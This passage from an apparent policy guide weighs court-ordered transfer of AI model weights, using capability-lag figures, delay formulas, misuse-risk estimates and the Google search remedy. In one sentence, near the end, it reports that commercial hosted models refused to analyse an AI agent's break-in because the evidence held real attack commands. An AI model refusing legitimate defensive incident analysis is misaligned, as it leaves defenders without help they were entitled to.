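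Anterola and colleagues assumed these figures rather than measuring them, and describe them as targets for an audit. They also assume that vetting works worst against the most dangerous applicants. Vetting leaves 0.1% of the exposure for unskilled criminals but 9% for states, which can pose as legitimate companies. A court that orders vetted access should therefore ask for evidence about fake companies and stolen accounts, not just a description of the application form.

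In the table, the expected harm from a leak of the rival's copy is $250 million a month, at a *p* of 0.5%. Transferring the weights immediately then loses $825 million, and a court might hope to avoid that loss by delaying the transfer.

### How long a delay would have to be

The calculation needs two lags, since the gain ends when open-weight models catch up in general capability and the cyber risk ends when they catch up in hacking. Step 2 gave Epoch AI's figures as an average of four months in general and 6 to 7 months, or about 6.5, in cybersecurity. Counting from the model's release,

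remaining lead = lag − delay, or zero if the delay is longer

After a five-month delay, the model has no general lead over downloadable models but is still 1.5 months ahead in hacking. The rival could already download an equally good model for most purposes, while a thief would still gain more hacking capability than any download offers. After seven months both leads are gone, so there is no longer a reason for the order.

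This result depends on the lags chosen. The like-for-like general figure from Step 2 is six months, not four. The ranking of the two lags can also reverse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a December 2025 model in general capability and a February 2026 model in hacking. That is a lag of about six months in general capability and four in hacking. The next table gives the net value of a transfer under each pair of lags, with *V* and *pH* unchanged.

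| Delay before the transfer | Lags of 4 and 6.5 months | Lags of 6 and 6.5 months | Lags of 6 and 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −825 | −425 | +200 |
| 4 months | −625 | −225 | +400 |
| 5 months | −375 | −175 | +200 |
| 7 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Net value in $ million (illustrative). The first lag in each pair is for general capability and the second for cybersecurity.*

With the first two pairs, delay reduces the loss but never produces a gain. With CAISI's pair, a four-month delay doubles the value of the order, because by then open-weight models have caught up in dangerous capabilities but are still two months behind in useful ones. Delay is therefore worth ordering only when open-weight models catch up in dangerous capabilities before they catch up in the ones customers want.

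A court can't know this in advance from past averages. It could order the transfer to take place once an independent tester finds that an open-weight model matches the closed one on each serious hazard, rather than on a fixed date. If the closed model's general lead has also gone by then, nobody will have lost much by waiting.

Delay may have a second benefit, because AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models. Whether they use it is another matter. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out:

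chance = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

Here *t* is the length of the delay in years, *m* is the rate at which defenders finish their work and *s* is the rate at which attackers find substitutes. Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 and 0.95 a year, so defenders take about five months on average and attackers about a year. At these rates, a five-month delay succeeds 55% of the time and a seven-month delay 63%. No delay, however long, would succeed more than 72% of the time. In another of Commey's examples, with slow defenders and fast attackers, a one-year delay succeeds only 11% of the time.

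A head start for defenders also has to last until users receive a fix, not just until a developer writes it. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for six releases and at about $1,000 each.

### An order for one model or for every future model

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and by April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had passed it on Epoch AI's general index. Suppose a rival had sued for access to GPT-5 on the day of its release, and the case had taken as long as the Google search case, almost five years from filing to remedy. The order would have come in mid-2030, more than four years after Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5.

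Even that may be optimistic, since a remedy decision doesn't end a case. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the judge refused to pause parts of the Google remedy because the data-sharing was still months away. He wrote that nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm it might do. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed on 21 October, was marked as awaiting a date for oral argument. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides had asked for the argument to be held as early as 9 December.

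An order that names one model would therefore do almost no harm or good, because *w* is zero by the time it takes effect. The exception is if a court can issue the order within weeks as an interim measure.

An order that covers each new model as it appears keeps access at the frontier, so the number of months to count is the length of the order rather than the lag of any one model. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) in the Google case contains both types of duty. Google must give qualified competitors certain data about the web pages in its search index, which FindLaw describes as a one-time release, and supply them with live search results under five-year licences. The index data starts to go out of date on delivery, while the live results improve whenever Google's do.

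Suppose a court makes a continuing order for six years, and the developer's models cross the hazard threshold after two. Using the figures for Crest from the threshold example, the order produces a gain of $150 million a month for 24 months, or $3.6 billion, and then a loss of $300 million a month for 48 months, or $14.4 billion. A judge who weighed only the model on sale at the time of trial would miss the loss. If the order let the developer withhold any model that an independent tester found above the threshold, and the test took three months, the loss would be $900 million and the net gain would be $2.7 billion.

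Such an order could copy some terms of the Google judgment. Competitors must requalify every year, including on data security, and either side can ask the court to modify the terms. In the first year, a competitor may use Google's live results for at most 40% of its US searches, and this cap falls over five years so that the competitor has to build its own capability. A similar cap in an AI order would limit how long a rival could avoid training its own model. It would suit rival developers better than application makers, who never planned to train one.

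The judgment is a weaker precedent for compelling access to the models themselves, because it states that Google's duty to share user data doesn't require disclosing trained language models.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all harm as a monthly flow, but some costs arise only once. Commey's more elaborate model subtracts a separate amount for losses caused by the inability to recall published weights. Such a cost can make the answer depend on the length of the lead. If an order gains $100 million a month and has a one-time cost of $500 million, it produces a net loss of $100 million over a four-month lead and a net gain of $100 million over a six-month lead.

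A single *p* also doesn't distinguish between kinds of attacker. Restricting a model delays only those who can't steal it, distil it or find something comparable. In one of Commey's examples, attackers would need five years on average to find a substitute, and defenders would need eight months. Publishing the weights then adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders, measured one year later. If attackers would find a substitute sooner than defenders, release can help defenders more. An assessor should estimate *p* separately for states, professional gangs and casual criminals, and add up the results.

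*V* covers only competition. Tse and colleagues list other benefits of open weights, including outside scrutiny, safety research and a wider spread of power. A transfer to one rival would provide few of these unless the rival let others use its copy. Some defenders need weights they can run themselves. Commey describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by an AI agent in July 2026. Commercial hosted models refused to analyse the attack because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

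The formula also leaves out the effects on investment and on the race between developers, discussed in Step 5. An assessor who can put a monthly figure on these effects can add it to *V* or subtract it.

It also doesn't account for who bears the loss. The gain goes mostly to software companies and their customers, while the victims of an attack may never have used the model. Some people would accept a smaller expected gain to avoid a small chance of disaster. This matters most for biology, where *H* could be far above $50 billion. If an epidemic would cost $5 trillion, the break-even risk falls to 0.004% a month, or one chance in 25,000. No trial with a few hundred novices could detect a change that small. For such hazards the assessor has to rely on the form of access and the safeguards, because the estimate of *p* will never be precise enough.

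Even a fuller model requires judgment. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to unrestricted weights, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best under some of them. Controlled access was best in 18% of the combinations. That share fell to 8% with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32% with a wider one. An assessor should therefore publish the inputs along with the answer, and say which inputs, if changed, would reverse it.

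### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to use one lag for every hazard, because general indexes are the easiest to find. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the non-profit SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and cyber tasks. "A few months" is too vague to set a delay. If the true lag in biology were ten months, a seven-month delay would remove the cyber lead but leave three months of exposure in biology, the hazard with the largest *H*.

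Another error is to use open weights as the baseline when assessing a duty to provide hosted access. Crest is already on sale with safeguards, so an assessor who counts all 35 of its extra test attacks might overstate *p*, entering 1% instead of 0.01%. That would turn the $780 million gain from the generally sold model into a loss of $1.2 billion.

Gain and risk both grow with the length of the lead, but each side is also tempted to increase only its own figure. Suppose *V* is $200 million a month, *pH* is $150 million a month and the lead lengthens from four months to eight. The order's net value doubles from $200 million to $400 million. An opponent who counts eight months of risk but only four months of gain will report a loss of $400 million. A supporter who counts eight months of gain but only four months of risk can make an order that loses money look worthwhile.

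Dominance doesn't prove that a firm's model has a lead, as the Google search case showed. If the firm's power comes from something other than its model, *V* should be close to zero however large the firm is. Assuming that a dominant firm has a lead can also exaggerate the danger, because a firm that sells only Par has nothing an attacker can't already download.
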